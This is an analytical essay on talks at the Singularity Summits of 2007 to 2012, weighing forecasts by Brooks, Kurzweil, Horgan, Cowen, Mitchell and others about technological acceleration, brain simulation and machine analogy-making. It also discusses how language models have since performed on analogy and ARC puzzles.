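A good example is a neural network that Google's researchers had trained on 10 million images from videos. The network was a program made of many layers of simple units, each layer taking its input from the one below. It had a billion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns, and training it took 16,000 processors.

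In 2007 hierarchy and learning had been separate items on the list, and the network combined them. Nobody had to tell it that lines make up faces, because it built its own layers of features from the pictures. It made no use of probabilistic first-order logic, so for this task, at least, researchers could do without the first item on the list. (On efficiency there was plainly some way to go, if looking at pictures took 16,000 processors.)

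The advance also shows how little he could have learned from his Google Scholar search. Neural networks were an old idea that began to work much better when researchers gave them more data and computing power. Counting how often people claimed to have done something unprecedented would not reveal such a change.

### Brooks: "a period not an event"

Besides working at MIT, Brooks co-founded iRobot, which made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and robots for the US Army. goatchurch (2007) quotes him at length in *The Panasonic Professor*. Brooks told the audience that he hadn't been involved with the institute before, so he had looked up what it meant by the singularity and found the definition "the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence". He titled his talk "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event", whereas the institute's definition sounds like something that happens on a particular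 day.

His argument was mostly about how people imagine the future. He said Hollywood takes the world "exactly as it is, and then we add one thing". A film puts a superintelligent robot among today's houses, jobs and people. But he argued that when general AI appears, the world will already have changed. He compared us to the Parisians who watched the first hot-air balloons over their city in 1783. Corwin (2007) reports in *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* that he said they had no grounds for speculating about aircraft noise or crowded skies.

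Brooks expected people to change too. He described how AI might grow out of robots that look after us at home, or out of brain implants descended from the cochlear implants that some deaf people already use. By the time machines were as intelligent as people, there might be no sharp line between the two. *I think I saw this movie* (2007) reproduces a press report that quotes him as saying that "who is us and who is them" would become a different sort of question.

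This is a good objection to stories in which a robot takes over an otherwise familiar world, and it makes Kurzweil's version, in which people merge with their machines, look more natural. It is less effective against a hard takeoff. The world could change slowly for fifty years and then very fast once somebody builds a machine that can improve itself, although people with implants might be better able to keep up. The balloon comparison also applies to Brooks's own scenarios. If the Parisians could not foresee air travel, we probably can't foresee what home robots and implants will lead to either.

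Brooks also argued against the idea that AI could come about by accident. Others at the meeting took this possibility seriously, including James Hughes, who directed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Hughes speculated that minds with wills of their own could evolve from the primitive AIs already on the internet. Brooks thought this was about as plausible as accidentally building a Boeing 747 in your back yard. The comparison seems right for a machine that nobody is trying to build, but people would design Good's machine on purpose, and the Singularity Institute worried mainly about what they might get wrong.

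Brooks expected gradual change, so he wanted people to deal with some problems before general AI arrived. One was whether to let armed robots choose their own targets. He said that none of his company's PackBots carried machine guns, and that it was time to write rules for independent targeting into the Geneva Conventions. A questioner asked whether it was wise to develop AI in robots for the US government at all. Brooks replied that scientists had faced that question since Leonardo da Vinci and that it was not specific to AI. goatchurch considered this answer an evasion.

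### The iPod and the robot car

Brooks liked the saying that people overestimate technology in the short term and underestimate it in the long term. He credited it to Clarke, but in Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) he credited it to Roy Amara, a co-founder of the Institute for the Future. The saying is hard to refute because it doesn't specify how long the short term lasts. Brooks also gave some figures that readers can check.

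Lamis (2007), in *[Exclusive] Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*, reports that he used the iPod, Apple's portable music player, to illustrate exponential growth. His formula for how much storage an iPod costing $400 would have was

10 gigabytes × 2^(year − 2003)

The capacity of an iPod doubles every year. Brooks said an iPod would hold the contents of the Library of Congress by 2013 and every film ever made by 2020.

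| Year | Capacity from the formula | Largest iPod on sale |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 160 GB | 160 GB |
| 2013 | 10,240 GB (about 10 terabytes) | 160 GB |
| 2020 | 1,310,720 GB (about 1.3 petabytes) | 256 GB |

The formula was exactly right in the month Brooks presented it, but it stopped working almost immediately. Its prediction was too high by a factor of 64 by 2013 and about 5,000 by 2020. Part of the reason is that few people needed a pocket device that stored everything once they could stream music and films. Apple also switched to flash memory, which held less per dollar than a hard disk but was smaller and tougher. Storage kept getting cheaper, but not nearly fast enough to put 1.3 petabytes in a $400 device.

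Lamis took the formula as a forecast and wrote that Brooks was making a case for applying exponential growth models to robotics. Brooks had opened by saying that predicting the future is sometimes hard, so he may have meant the dates less literally than they sound, but nothing in Lamis's account suggests that he was using the iPod as a warning. He was extrapolating a trend as Kurzweil did, but less carefully, because Kurzweil usually extended trends in the price of computing, which can continue after any one product disappears.

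Brooks's robot car example was about the past. He showed a video of a 1978 robot cart that took six hours to travel 20 metres on its own. He compared it with Stanley, the driverless car from Thrun's team at Stanford, which had covered the whole course of its desert race in about the same time. He concluded that the distance a vehicle could drive itself had doubled every two years. His arithmetic is correct, since the 2005 race was 212 kilometres long, about 10,600 times as far as the cart went, or a little over 13 doublings in 27 years.

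But two points will fit any curve you like, and other robot cars don't fit this one. Doubling every two years from 1978 gives about 450 metres in six hours by 1987. An interview in Luckbox recalls that in 1987 a car near Munich drove itself along a motorway for ten miles at over 55 miles an hour, which takes about eleven minutes. (The motorway was a much easier place to drive than a desert, so progress depended a lot on the task.)

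The trend in Brooks's measure also couldn't have continued for long. He held the time roughly fixed, so he was really measuring speed. Ten more doublings would have meant a car covering 217,000 kilometres in one drive of about seven hours in 2025, which is faster than a satellite in low orbit. A more useful measure would have been how far a car can go before a person has to take over. Lamis doesn't say that Brooks extended this trend into the future, and in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, Brooks later described himself as pessimistic about when truly self-driving cars would arrive.

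### What they were sceptical about

Brooks was hardly a sceptic in 2007. He told the audience that the world would be different before general AI came, then added, "Notice I said 'when', not 'if'." Corwin reports a "reality check" in which Brooks suggested that people might not be smart enough to build such a machine, but Brooks raised this as one of several scenarios at the end of the talk and did not present it as his own view. He disagreed with the institute about whether the singularity would be a sudden break, and neither goatchurch, Corwin nor Lamis recorded him giving a date for it.

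Norvig was more of a sceptic about dates, acceleration outside computing and a hard takeoff, which he still rejects in Info-Tech's *Our Guest Peter Norvig Discusses*. But his view of the dates was looser than this suggests. Ben Goertzel (2007), who ran a small AI company, describes in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* how Norvig introduced him at Google that spring. Norvig joked that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had asked about building a thinking machine, so he had altered the project planning software to reach 2030 and entered "Human-level intelligence" for that year. Within an hour, he said, a colleague had added a Macintosh version, due 90 days later. Goertzel took this as a half-serious estimate. A joke is weak evidence of Norvig's view, but the date in it was only a year later than Kurzweil's.

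Norvig agreed with the institute that the subject deserved attention. In the interview in *2 Day Workshop on Rule Based Expert Systems*, he said that people had to start thinking about the singularity now, however likely or distant they believed it to be. He also took Friendly AI seriously. At NASA he had worked on methods for proving that a program has a certain property, for example that it will never deadlock (a state in which its parts all stop and wait for one another). He thought the same methods might one day prove that a program would never be unfriendly, but that someone would first have to define "friendly", which would be much harder than defining deadlock.

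## Did John Horgan and Tyler Cowen show that progress is not speeding up?

Horgan and Cowen showed this for some fields, but not in general. Decades of faster computers had done much less for medicine, energy and ordinary incomes than Kurzweil's curves might lead you to expect. Neither showed that computing was slowing down, or that slow progress elsewhere would hold back AI. The organisers staged debates between Horgan and Kurzweil in 2008, and between Cowen and Michael Vassar, by then the institute's president, in 2011.

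### Horgan's flat fields

Horgan's debate followed a special report on the singularity in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, that June. Glenn Zorpette, the editor who introduced the report, also took part in the debate. He explained in *Waiting for the Rapture* that he had mostly chosen contributors who were not on record for or against the idea. Dharmendra Modha, an IBM researcher who spoke the same day, enjoyed a discussion that Zorpette moderated, probably this one.

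Zorpette was scathing about singularity enthusiasts' optimism, but he agreed with them on the main philosophical point, that a machine could reproduce the brain's functions, including consciousness. He called the brain "a very powerful and very odd computer" and thought such a machine was only a matter of time. He therefore disagreed with Kurzweil mainly about timing.

Horgan's disagreement was broader. According to *The Singularity will go mainstream* (Wood, 2008), he gave the audience five examples of fields where progress had been flat: nuclear fusion, ending infectious disease, Richard Nixon's "war on cancer", gene therapy and the treatment of mental illness. Horgan also said that singularity enthusiasts talked in a way better suited to religion than science, and that this could damage science when it badly needed public support.

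Horgan's list usefully balances a talk full of rising curves, but it can't show what progress is like overall. He picked five disappointments, just as Kurzweil picked technologies that had done well. To find out which is typical, you would have to choose the fields before knowing how they turned out.

Whether progress looks flat also depends on what you measure. Fusion researchers multiply the density of a plasma (a very hot gas) by its temperature and by how long it holds its heat. This "triple product" rose about ten-thousandfold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, doubling roughly every two years, much like Moore's law. It then stalled for about two decades because the next step needed a far bigger and more expensive machine. Fusion therefore improved exponentially on this measure for thirty years without producing useful electricity. This record counts against Horgan's claim that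 the field was flat, but also against the assumption that such curves continue.

Horgan's example still holds for electricity. In April 2025, the National Ignition Facility in California got 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from a laser pulse of about 2.1 megajoules. But its lasers draw some 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so the reaction released only about 3% as much energy as the lasers drew. No company yet sells electricity from a fusion plant.

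Cancer was a poor example even when Horgan spoke in 2008, because the American death rate, adjusted for age, had been falling since its peak in 1991. According to figures published in 2025, it had fallen by about a third by 2022. That is real progress, but it averages only 1.3% a year, which would halve the death rate roughly every fifty years. Much of the fall also happened because people gave up smoking.

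Gene therapy is the example that later events have weakened most. In late 2023, British and American regulators approved a treatment for sickle-cell disease that edits patients' own blood stem cells. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene edit that they and their colleagues had designed in about six months for his particular mutation. Few patients have had such treatments so far, but the field is no longer stagnant.

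### Kurzweil's answer

Kurzweil agreed with Horgan that not every technology improves exponentially. As Wood reports, he said that the ones that become information sciences do, and that medicine was turning into one. His book's graphs had tended to stop around 2002, so he showed new versions that ran to 2007. Wood had sometimes thought that Kurzweil overstated his case, but found him clear and restrained this time. (The following year Kurzweil devoted a whole talk to his critics, which The New Atlantis (2009) covered.)

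He had good evidence for computing itself, and fusion's troubles had no bearing on it. Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, told the same Summit that in one sense Moore's law "ended last year", because the standard way of making transistors had reached its limit. Grossman (2008), in *Will machines outsmart man?*, reports that Intel's engineers then reinvented the transistor with new materials.

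Kurzweil's claim about information sciences is harder to test, because he can say that any field that speeds up has become an information science and that any other field has not become one yet. He needed a way to identify such fields in advance, and evidence that their results improve and not only their data.

Those two can come apart because computing speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a share *s* of a job consists of calculation, and computers make that share *f* times faster. The whole job then gets faster by a factor of

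1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*f*)

If a drug takes ten years to develop and three of those years are calculation, then *s* is 0.3. Even with an infinitely fast computer, the other seven years remain, so the process becomes only about 1.4 times as fast.

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine is a good illustration. The company settled the design in January 2020, within about two days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome. US regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, because Moderna still had to manufacture it and test it on people. If the design had taken no time, the vaccine would have arrived about two days sooner. Kurzweil could fairly reply that eleven months was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine and that digital methods helped make it possible, but doubling the computing power again would have saved almost no time.

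Horgan made a similar complaint two years after the debate. In *Singularity Schtick*, published in Scientific American, he cited newspaper reports that the human genome had brought little medical benefit in the ten years since scientists announced the first draft, and that many attempts to treat Alzheimer's disease had failed. The genome was one of Kurzweil's favourite examples of exponential progress. His account of how fast scientists sequenced it was broadly right, but treatments came much more slowly.

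### The unknown code of the brain

Most of the fields on Horgan's list are not needed to build AI, but brain science mattered to Kurzweil's forecast because he expected to get the software for intelligence by reverse-engineering the brain. Horgan attacked this step in *The consciousness conundrum* (2008), his essay for the special report. He wrote that brain specialists found the singularity forecasts naive. Gerald Edelman, a Nobel laureate, pointed out that every brain is unique and keeps changing in response to experience. Horgan wondered whether there was some truth in the old joke that if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would not be smart enough to understand it. If so, reverse-engineering the brain might never succeed, rather than just taking longer than Kurzweil predicted.

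Horgan's main worry was that nobody knew the "neural code", the rules by which pulses in brain cells carry perceptions, memories and thoughts. For example, suppose a cell fires five pulses in a tenth of a second. If only the number of pulses matters, the message is just "five". But if the timing of each pulse matters to the nearest thousandth of a second, the five pulses can fall into 100 slots in

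100! ÷ (5! × 95!) = 75,287,520

different ways, and each could mean something different. Scientists who record the pulses without knowing which features matter can't tell what the cell is signalling, and can't be sure that a simulation has kept the part that does the work.

At the Summit, Horgan asked Kurzweil whether the neural code behind human reasoning would run on "a different substrate", something other than brain tissue. Kurzweil replied that the key was "amplifying intelligence". He predicted that a machine with emotional intelligence that passed the Turing test would convince people it was conscious, but conceded that this would not be "a philosophical demonstration". Grossman prints the question and answer together and may have left out part of the exchange. In the printed version, Kurzweil describes how people would judge a finished machine but not how anyone would find the code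 needed to build one.

He had given a fuller answer to a journalist who asked him about the special report. He complained that its critics had not read the chapter of his book that dealt with their objections, and repeated his argument that the genome is too short to hold a very complicated design. The cerebellum, for instance, repeats one basic pattern a few billion times with some random variation. This is a sensible reply to someone who thinks that billions of cells must mean billions of separate design decisions. It is weaker against Edelman, because what a person learns during life is not in the genome. Horgan replied in *Singularity Schtick* that geneticists and neuroscientists had spent the past decade or two finding deeper and deeper levels of complexity.

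Modha told the 2008 audience that he expected to simulate a whole human brain at full speed by 2018. His group at IBM had simulated a network on the scale of a rat's cortex, with 55 million neurons and 442 billion synapses, the connections between neurons. In 2012, IBM researchers ran a network with about 100 trillion synapses, roughly as many as a human brain has, but it ran some 1,500 times slower than real time and did not think. Modha had warned that any such simulation was a kind of "cartoon" of the real thing. No one had simulated a human mind by 2018, which is what you would expect if Horgan was right that researchers had the hardware but lacked the code.

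Neuroscientists still have no agreed neural code, but engineers built today's language models without one. A language model learns to predict text by adjusting billions of numbers, and its designers didn't need to know how a brain cell represents a word. Horgan was right about brain science, but that didn't refute Kurzweil's forecast for AI, because copying the brain wasn't the only way to get there. The forecast has held up better than Kurzweil's account of how it would come true.

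### Cowen's great stagnation

In Wood's account of the debate, Horgan only listed particular fields. His best-known book, *The End of Science* (1996), had gone much further and argued that most of the great scientific discoveries had already been made. But he did not accept every claim of decline. In *Singularity Schtick* he wrote that Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who dated the peak of innovation to 1873 or 1916, sounded "as kooky as Kurzweil". Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made a claim fairly close to Huebner's. He argued that growth in the United States had fallen, whereas Norvig had argued in 2007 only that growth was steady.

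Cowen's Summit talk had the same title as his book, *The Great Stagnation*, which had come out early in 2011. ITIF's *Debate on "The Great Stagnation"* (2011), the announcement of a think-tank event that March, summarises his thesis that median household income had stagnated since the 1970s because innovation no longer drove growth as it once had. On this view, the internet was dazzling but had added little to output, jobs or productivity.

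Cowen liked to illustrate this with his grandmother's life. econlife's *Is the problem stagnation or education?* (2011) recounts that cars, antibiotics and refrigerators had transformed her life, and that he thought relatively little had changed since. He gave his main figures a month after the Summit, at a business conference called Techonomy. According to Worth, he said that median income had not risen since 1997 and was only about 25% higher than in 1973.

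In the 26 years before 1973, the income of a typical American family had roughly doubled. The two periods compare as follows:

| | 1947–1973 | 1973–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Total rise in median income | about 100% | about 25% |
| Growth per year | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Time to double at that rate | 26 years | nearly 120 years |

If the earlier rate had continued, typical incomes would have been more than twice as high in 2011 as they actually were.

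Productivity followed a similar pattern. Output per hour of work grew by about 2.8% a year until 1973 and about half as fast for the next two decades. Growth sped up from the mid-1990s to the early 2000s, then slowed again. Cowen also told the Techonomy audience that Americans were generating new ideas at about a sixth of the rate of the 1920s and 1930s.

Nobody can count ideas directly, so economists usually estimate their effect from what is left over when they have accounted for everything else. This leftover is called the Solow residual, after the economist Robert Solow. With typical weights for capital (machines and buildings) and labour, it is

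growth of output − ⅓ × growth of capital − ⅔ × growth of hours worked

For example, if output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and hours by 1%, the residual is 3 − 1.33 − 0.67 = 1%. If statisticians overlooked improvements in the machines and capital really grew by 5.5%, the residual is only 0.5%. (In practice it would fall by less, because making better machines also counts as output.) In a comment at Econlib (2011), an economist used this point to suggest that both Cowen and his opponents could be right. In that case, investment in new technology would have grown faster than the figures showed, and new ideas would have accounted for even less of the growth.

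The residual is therefore a rough guide to invention and can lag behind it. Solow joked in the 1980s that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *Great Stagnation or Technological Renaissance* notes that computers did eventually show up there, in the boom that began in the late 1990s. It also says Cowen thought that the internet gave people "cheap fun" but not jobs or incomes. That fairly describes the internet's effect on the figures, but if people enjoy something that costs them almost nothing, their lives have improved even though their measured income has barely changed.

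Median income is an even worse guide, because it depends on who gets the gains. American output per person rose by about 80% between 1973 and 2011. If median income had kept pace, it would also have risen by 80%, compared with about 175% at the old rate. Slower growth therefore explains only around half of the shortfall. The rest arose because typical incomes fell behind the average, and partly because statisticians measure the two differently. A reader of Econlib's post made this objection, complaining that Cowen kept returning to stagnant wages without explaining why slow technological progress should hurt the relatively poor most.

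Erik Brynjolfsson, the MIT economist who opposed Cowen at Techonomy, thought that digital technology was changing work so quickly that many people, especially the less skilled, were falling behind. On this view, a flat median income is a sign of rapid technological change. Income figures alone can't settle which economist was right, since they fit both explanations.

Cowen did not expect the stagnation to last for ever, and wrote in his book's subtitle that America would "(eventually) feel better". Reason's *Is the Great Stagnation Over?* (2021) reported that he joined an online panel that year whose members broadly agreed the stagnation was coming to an end. The figures since then have been better, but not dramatically. According to US government figures published in September 2025, median household income in 2024 was roughly a fifth higher than in 1997. It is no longer true that incomes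 haven't risen since 1997, but the increase is about 0.7% a year, hardly more than the rate Cowen complained about. Productivity has grown by around 2% a year since the end of 2019, which is faster than in the decade before but still slower than before 1973.

### Cowen against Vassar

MIRI offers a recording of Cowen's Summit talk, but no recording or transcript of his debate with Vassar. The two men may have disagreed less about the past than the word "debate" suggests. Yudkowsky had named Vassar among those who doubted that technological change was accelerating, and the institute's case did not depend on a rising growth rate. Vassar could have accepted all of Cowen's figures and still believed that a self-improving machine would one day change everything.

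To refute that belief, Cowen would have had to show that whatever slowed the economy would also stop people from building such a machine. He might have argued, for example, that new ideas were getting harder to find in every field, including AI. That would be a serious argument, because Yudkowsky's *k* may then be below 1. But Cowen's figures cover the whole economy, and AI research was a tiny part of it.

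A tiny part of an economy can grow quickly for a long time while the whole grows slowly. Suppose an industry makes up 0.1% of an economy that grows by 2% a year, and the industry grows by 50% a year. Its share grows by a factor of 1.5 ÷ 1.02, or about 1.47, every year, so it reaches 10% in about twelve years. For most of that time, it would barely affect the national figures. After that, the industry would have to either slow down or raise the growth rate of the whole economy, which would end the stagnation Cowen describes.

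## What did scientists of mind and brain say stood in the way of human-level AI?

Melanie Mitchell gave the clearest answer at the last Summit, in 2012. She said that intelligence depends on analogy, the ability to see one situation as like another, and that machines did not understand what they were dealing with. Gary Marcus spoke about the faults of the human mind, Dennis Bray about living cells, and Christof Koch about consciousness. Only Bray's subject suggested a serious obstacle to building AI. None of the four is reported to have called human-level AI impossible in these talks. The philosopher David Chalmers, another outsider, thought that it would arrive within centuries and lead to far greater intelligence, unless something prevented it.

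### The barrier of meaning

Mitchell, then a professor of computer science at Portland State University, called her talk "AI and the Barrier of Meaning". The phrase comes from the mathematician and philosopher Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered in 1986 "whether or when artificial intelligence will ever crash the barrier of meaning". *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (Mitchell, 2020) describes the barrier as a supposed difference between people, who actually understand the situations they meet, and even the most advanced AI systems, which lack a human-like understanding of the concepts we try to teach them.

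Rota was writing in memory of his friend Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician who had worked on the hydrogen bomb. He recalled Ulam saying that people see a piece of metal *as* a key and a man in a car *as* a passenger. A camera can record the metal and the man, but they are a key and a passenger because of how people use locks and cars. Ulam thought that AI would not get very far until somebody worked out the mathematics of the word "as".

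Mitchell thought people did this largely by analogy. Wendy Grossman's *Finding the gorilla* (2012) reports that Mitchell called analogies key to human intelligence. Mitchell's examples included John von Neumann's comparison of the brain to a computer and Darwin's comparison of competition in evolution to competition in an economy. Grossman objected that the first comparison might be entirely wrong, because computers return data exactly as stored, whereas people embellish their memories and lose parts of them. That difference is real, but it doesn't weaken Mitchell's case much, because an analogy can start a useful line of thought and still fail in places. It does make the task harder for a machine, which would have to find a likeness and also notice where it fails.

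Mitchell added that much of our humour depends on analogies, and showed a clip of Watson, the IBM question-answering program that had beaten two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. (David Ferrucci, who led the IBM team, and Ken Jennings, one of the beaten champions, both spoke at that year's Summit.) In the clip Watson asks for the category "Chicks dig me". Grossman thought this was funny because the audience knew that Watson didn't understand what it was saying, and because Watson was nearly the opposite of anything "chicks" are supposed to dig. The category title was also a pun, since its clues were about women archaeologists, and Watson could answer such clues without getting the joke.

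Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored each one on many kinds of evidence, and pressed the buzzer if the best score was high enough. A mistake in the televised match shows what this method left out. One clue asked for the anatomical oddity of George Eyser, an American gymnast who won a gold medal in 1904. Watson answered "leg". Eyser was missing a leg, so Watson had found the right body part but had not said what was odd about it. Jennings had guessed that Eyser had only one hand, which was wrong but at least an oddity.

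Grossman doesn't report that Mitchell gave a date for human-level AI or called it impossible. Mitchell's argument implies that it was not near, because machines still lacked something basic. The abstract of her 2020 lecture, *Can Analogy Unlock AI’s Barrier of Meaning?*, leaves room for change, saying only that "at least current" systems arguably lack understanding.

### Copycat

Mitchell had worked on the problem since the 1980s. She had moved into computer science from physics and astronomy, a change she discussed in the Computing Community Consortium's *Interview with Melanie Mitchell Part 1* (2021). She and Hofstadter, her doctoral supervisor, wrote Copycat, a program that made analogies between short strings of letters.

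A typical puzzle is: if abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to? Most people say ijl. But several rules fit the example equally well:

| Rule that turns abc into abd | ijk becomes | xyz becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet | ijl | no answer |
| Replace the last letter with d | ijd | xyd |
| Replace every c with d | ijk | xyz |
| Replace the whole string with abd | abd | abd |

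Logic alone gives no reason to prefer the first rule. People prefer it because they see c as the last letter of the string and d as c's successor, and they look for letters that play the same roles in ijk. Seeing letters as having roles is a small example of what Ulam meant by "as".

The string xyz is harder because z has no successor. Hofstadter and Mitchell ruled out going back round to a, which would give xya, to make the program look for something else. The answer xyd is possible but rather dull, and wyz is more satisfying. The string abc starts at the beginning of the alphabet and runs forwards, while xyz, read from right to left, starts at the end and runs backwards. If you treat the two as mirror images, "last letter" becomes "first letter" and "successor" becomes "predecessor", so x changes to w. You have to change both ideas together, because changing only the position gives yyz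 and changing only the direction gives xyy, which are both weaker answers.

Copycat ran many small pieces of code, which it picked partly at random, instead of trying a list of rules in order. These pieces linked neighbouring letters, grouped them and matched parts of one string with parts of another. They were guided by a network of concepts in which "first" was close to "last" and "successor" to "predecessor". When a concept became active, the program could more easily swap related ones. Copycat also kept a number called the temperature, which was high when the parts of its description of the puzzle fitted together poorly. A high temperature made its choices more random.

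When Copycat failed to find the successor of z, its temperature rose and it began to take its description apart. The failure also drew attention to z as the end of the alphabet, which could bring up the letter a as the beginning and suggest matching the strings in reverse. Over many runs Copycat answered xyd much more often than wyz, but it rated wyz as the better answer, finishing at a lower temperature when it found it.

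In another puzzle, abc again becomes abd, and the program has to change mrrjjj in the same way. The letters come in groups of one, two and three, though they are not in alphabetical order. If you increase the length of the last group instead of advancing its letter, the answer is mrrjjjj, with four j's.

Copycat demonstrates well what Mitchell meant by flexible understanding, but it did not overcome the barrier. She and Hofstadter had to give the program its concepts, which covered little more than the alphabet, positions and groups. It had no concept of keys or archaeologists and could not learn. If researchers had to supply every human concept this way, human-level AI would be very far off.

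### Later tests of analogy

Language models learn their concepts from text, without anyone writing them in. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave GPT-3 several kinds of analogy problem, including letter strings modelled on Copycat's. The model matched or beat the students they tested on most of the problems, although nobody had designed it to make analogies. Either machines had acquired much of what Mitchell said they lacked, or the puzzles could be solved without it.

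Martha Lewis and Mitchell tested the second possibility by changing the order of the alphabet. Suppose you swap l and r, so that the letter after k is r. If abc becomes abd, then ijk should become ijr. A solver who understands "successor" looks up the new order, while one who relies on having often seen the usual alphabet is likely to say ijl. They found that people coped well with altered alphabets, but GPT models did much worse.

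Webb's group replied that the models had trouble counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which is a different skill from analogy. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to keep track of the letters, it did about as well as people. The defence is reasonable, because someone who loses their place in a list may still understand the puzzle. But the result shows only that the model could solve the altered puzzles with help, not how it had solved the ordinary ones.

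Mitchell's group has run similar tests with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Mitchell and her colleagues wrote a simpler set called ConceptARC, in which each group of puzzles contains variations on one concept, such as "inside and outside". Someone who understands the concept should be able to solve most of the puzzles in its group. In 2023, people solved about nine in ten of the ConceptARC puzzles and GPT-4 solved about a third.

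Two years later the best models matched people's scores when they received the grids as text. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Claas Beger, Mitchell and others asked the models to explain the rule behind each answer. Even when the answer was correct, the models' rules often relied on accidental features of the examples and missed the intended concept. People did this much less. With images the models gave far fewer correct answers, but they sometimes described the right concept and then failed to draw the grid. Scores therefore overstated the models' ability to abstract in text and understated it in images.

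This is good evidence that a correct answer doesn't prove a human-like understanding. It isn't conclusive about how the models worked, because a model may describe one rule and use another. (People can do this too.)

The scores have since risen a great deal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the official tests, reports in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that the model scored 97.5% on the original kind of ARC puzzle. A newer test, ARC-AGI-3, puts the solver in a series of small unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of them, but the best AI system scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. The foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in its standard set-up by September. In a second set-up, with features OpenAI had designed for managing what the model keeps in view, it scored 99.9%.

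Mitchell was right about Watson, but her diagnosis would have been a poor guide to how soon machines would solve abstract puzzles. It is still a reason to ask how they solve them. Mitchell, now at the Santa Fe Institute, still studies abstraction and analogy in people and AI.

### The faults of the human mind

Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, called his 2009 talk "The Fallibility and Improvability of the Human Mind". The New Atlantis reports that he compared the mind to the human spine, another product of evolution that works but has obvious faults. People forget where they left their keys, and they answer the same question differently depending on its wording, which psychologists call a framing effect. Marcus thought part of the trouble was that brains, unlike computers, do not store each item at a specific location. He concluded that human biology as it stands is an accident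 and that we could improve it "if we dare".

The talk did not deny that human-level AI was possible or near, and if anything it helped the enthusiasts by suggesting that human intelligence was far from the limit. Discover's *Singularity Summit 2009* drew the same conclusion from it, noting that an imperfectly engineered mind leaves plenty of room for improvement.

The live-blogger from The New Atlantis complained that Marcus had not considered whether an apparent defect might be useful. The criticism was fair, especially about memory. Human memory works by association, so a smell or a phrase can bring back an event from years ago. This causes mistakes, but it also lets a new situation remind you of an old one, which is how many analogies begin. A memory as orderly as a computer's would be better at recalling where you left your keys, but it might be worse at making analogies, the ability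 Mitchell thought machines lacked.

During the questions, someone asked about the few people who seem to remember everything. Marcus answered that they were obsessed with recording their lives, which strengthened their memories. He mentioned a woman who suffered because she could not forget bad things and a DJ who seemed quite happy, and the blogger asked for "more data points".

### Cells and consciousness

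Bray, a Cambridge biologist, spoke in 2010 on "What cells can do that robots can't". TIME quoted his argument in its 2011 cover article on the singularity. He accepted that the parts of a cell act somewhat like the parts of an electronic circuit, but said that a cell's parts can be in vastly more states. A cell can chemically modify a protein at many points, and what the protein does also depends on its location and what it is attached to. Bray thought this gave living things an almost unlimited capacity to store information about their past and prepare for the future.

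A large number of possible states doesn't mean that machines can't match cells. A protein with 20 sites, each of which the cell can switch on or off, has 2^20 possible states, or just over a million, but so do 20 bits of computer memory.

Bray's point matters more as an argument about how much computing power a brain simulation would need. Kurzweil's estimate assumed that a simulation could leave out most of the chemistry inside each cell. If that chemistry turned out to be essential and multiplied the computation by a million, the hardware would need another 20 doublings, or about twenty years at one doubling a year. That would seriously delay copying a brain, but it would not affect a machine that worked in some other way. In the passage that TIME printed, Bray neither denied that such a machine was possible nor said when to expect one.

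Other speakers at the same Summit were more hopeful about learning from biology. MIRI lists a talk by the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski called "Reverse-engineering brains is within reach". Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind that year, proposed combining neuroscience with machine learning. This approach requires knowing the brain's general methods but not the state of each protein.

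In 2011 Koch, a neuroscientist at the California Institute of Technology, spoke on "The neurobiology and mathematics of consciousness". He favoured the psychiatrist Giulio Tononi's theory that consciousness is "integrated information", meaning the information a system has as a whole beyond what its parts have separately. A digital camera's millions of light sensors can register an enormous number of different pictures, but each sensor would work the same way if it were cut off from the others, so the camera has almost no integrated information. A brain's parts constantly affect one another, and on this theory that is why a brain has experiences and a camera does not.

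This theory was about which systems have experiences, and it gives no reason to think that human-level AI is impossible or far off. Koch and Tononi had written in IEEE Spectrum's 2008 special report that machines could in principle be conscious. In later work Koch argued that ordinary digital computers would not be, however cleverly they behaved. Even if he was right, Good's argument depends only on a machine that can design better machines, and it may not matter whether that machine is conscious.

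### Kurzweil answers his critics

Most of Kurzweil's 2009 talk about his critics came straight from his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, which has a long chapter of replies to objections, according to The New Atlantis. The live-blogger thought Kurzweil had chosen easy targets and avoided the smartest critics.

Kurzweil's best reply was to people who simply found the singularity incredible. He listed things computers now did that critics had once said they could not do. He added that an achievement stops impressing people when they understand how it works. Genome sequencing and self-driving cars had already begun to seem ordinary. He was right that "I can't imagine a machine doing that" has a poor record as an argument, and its record has become much worse since. But a list of things computers were wrongly said never to be able to do shows only that critics were too confident. A list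 of forecasts that AI was only a few years away, such as Voss's, would give the opposite impression.

The book also answers the objection that brains are too complicated. Besides arguing from the short genome, Kurzweil cited the engineer Lloyd Watts, whose software imitated several of the brain's hearing regions without simulating every cell. This answers Bray well where scientists know what a region does. But nobody could write a similar program for the regions involved in reasoning, because nobody knew well enough what the program should do.

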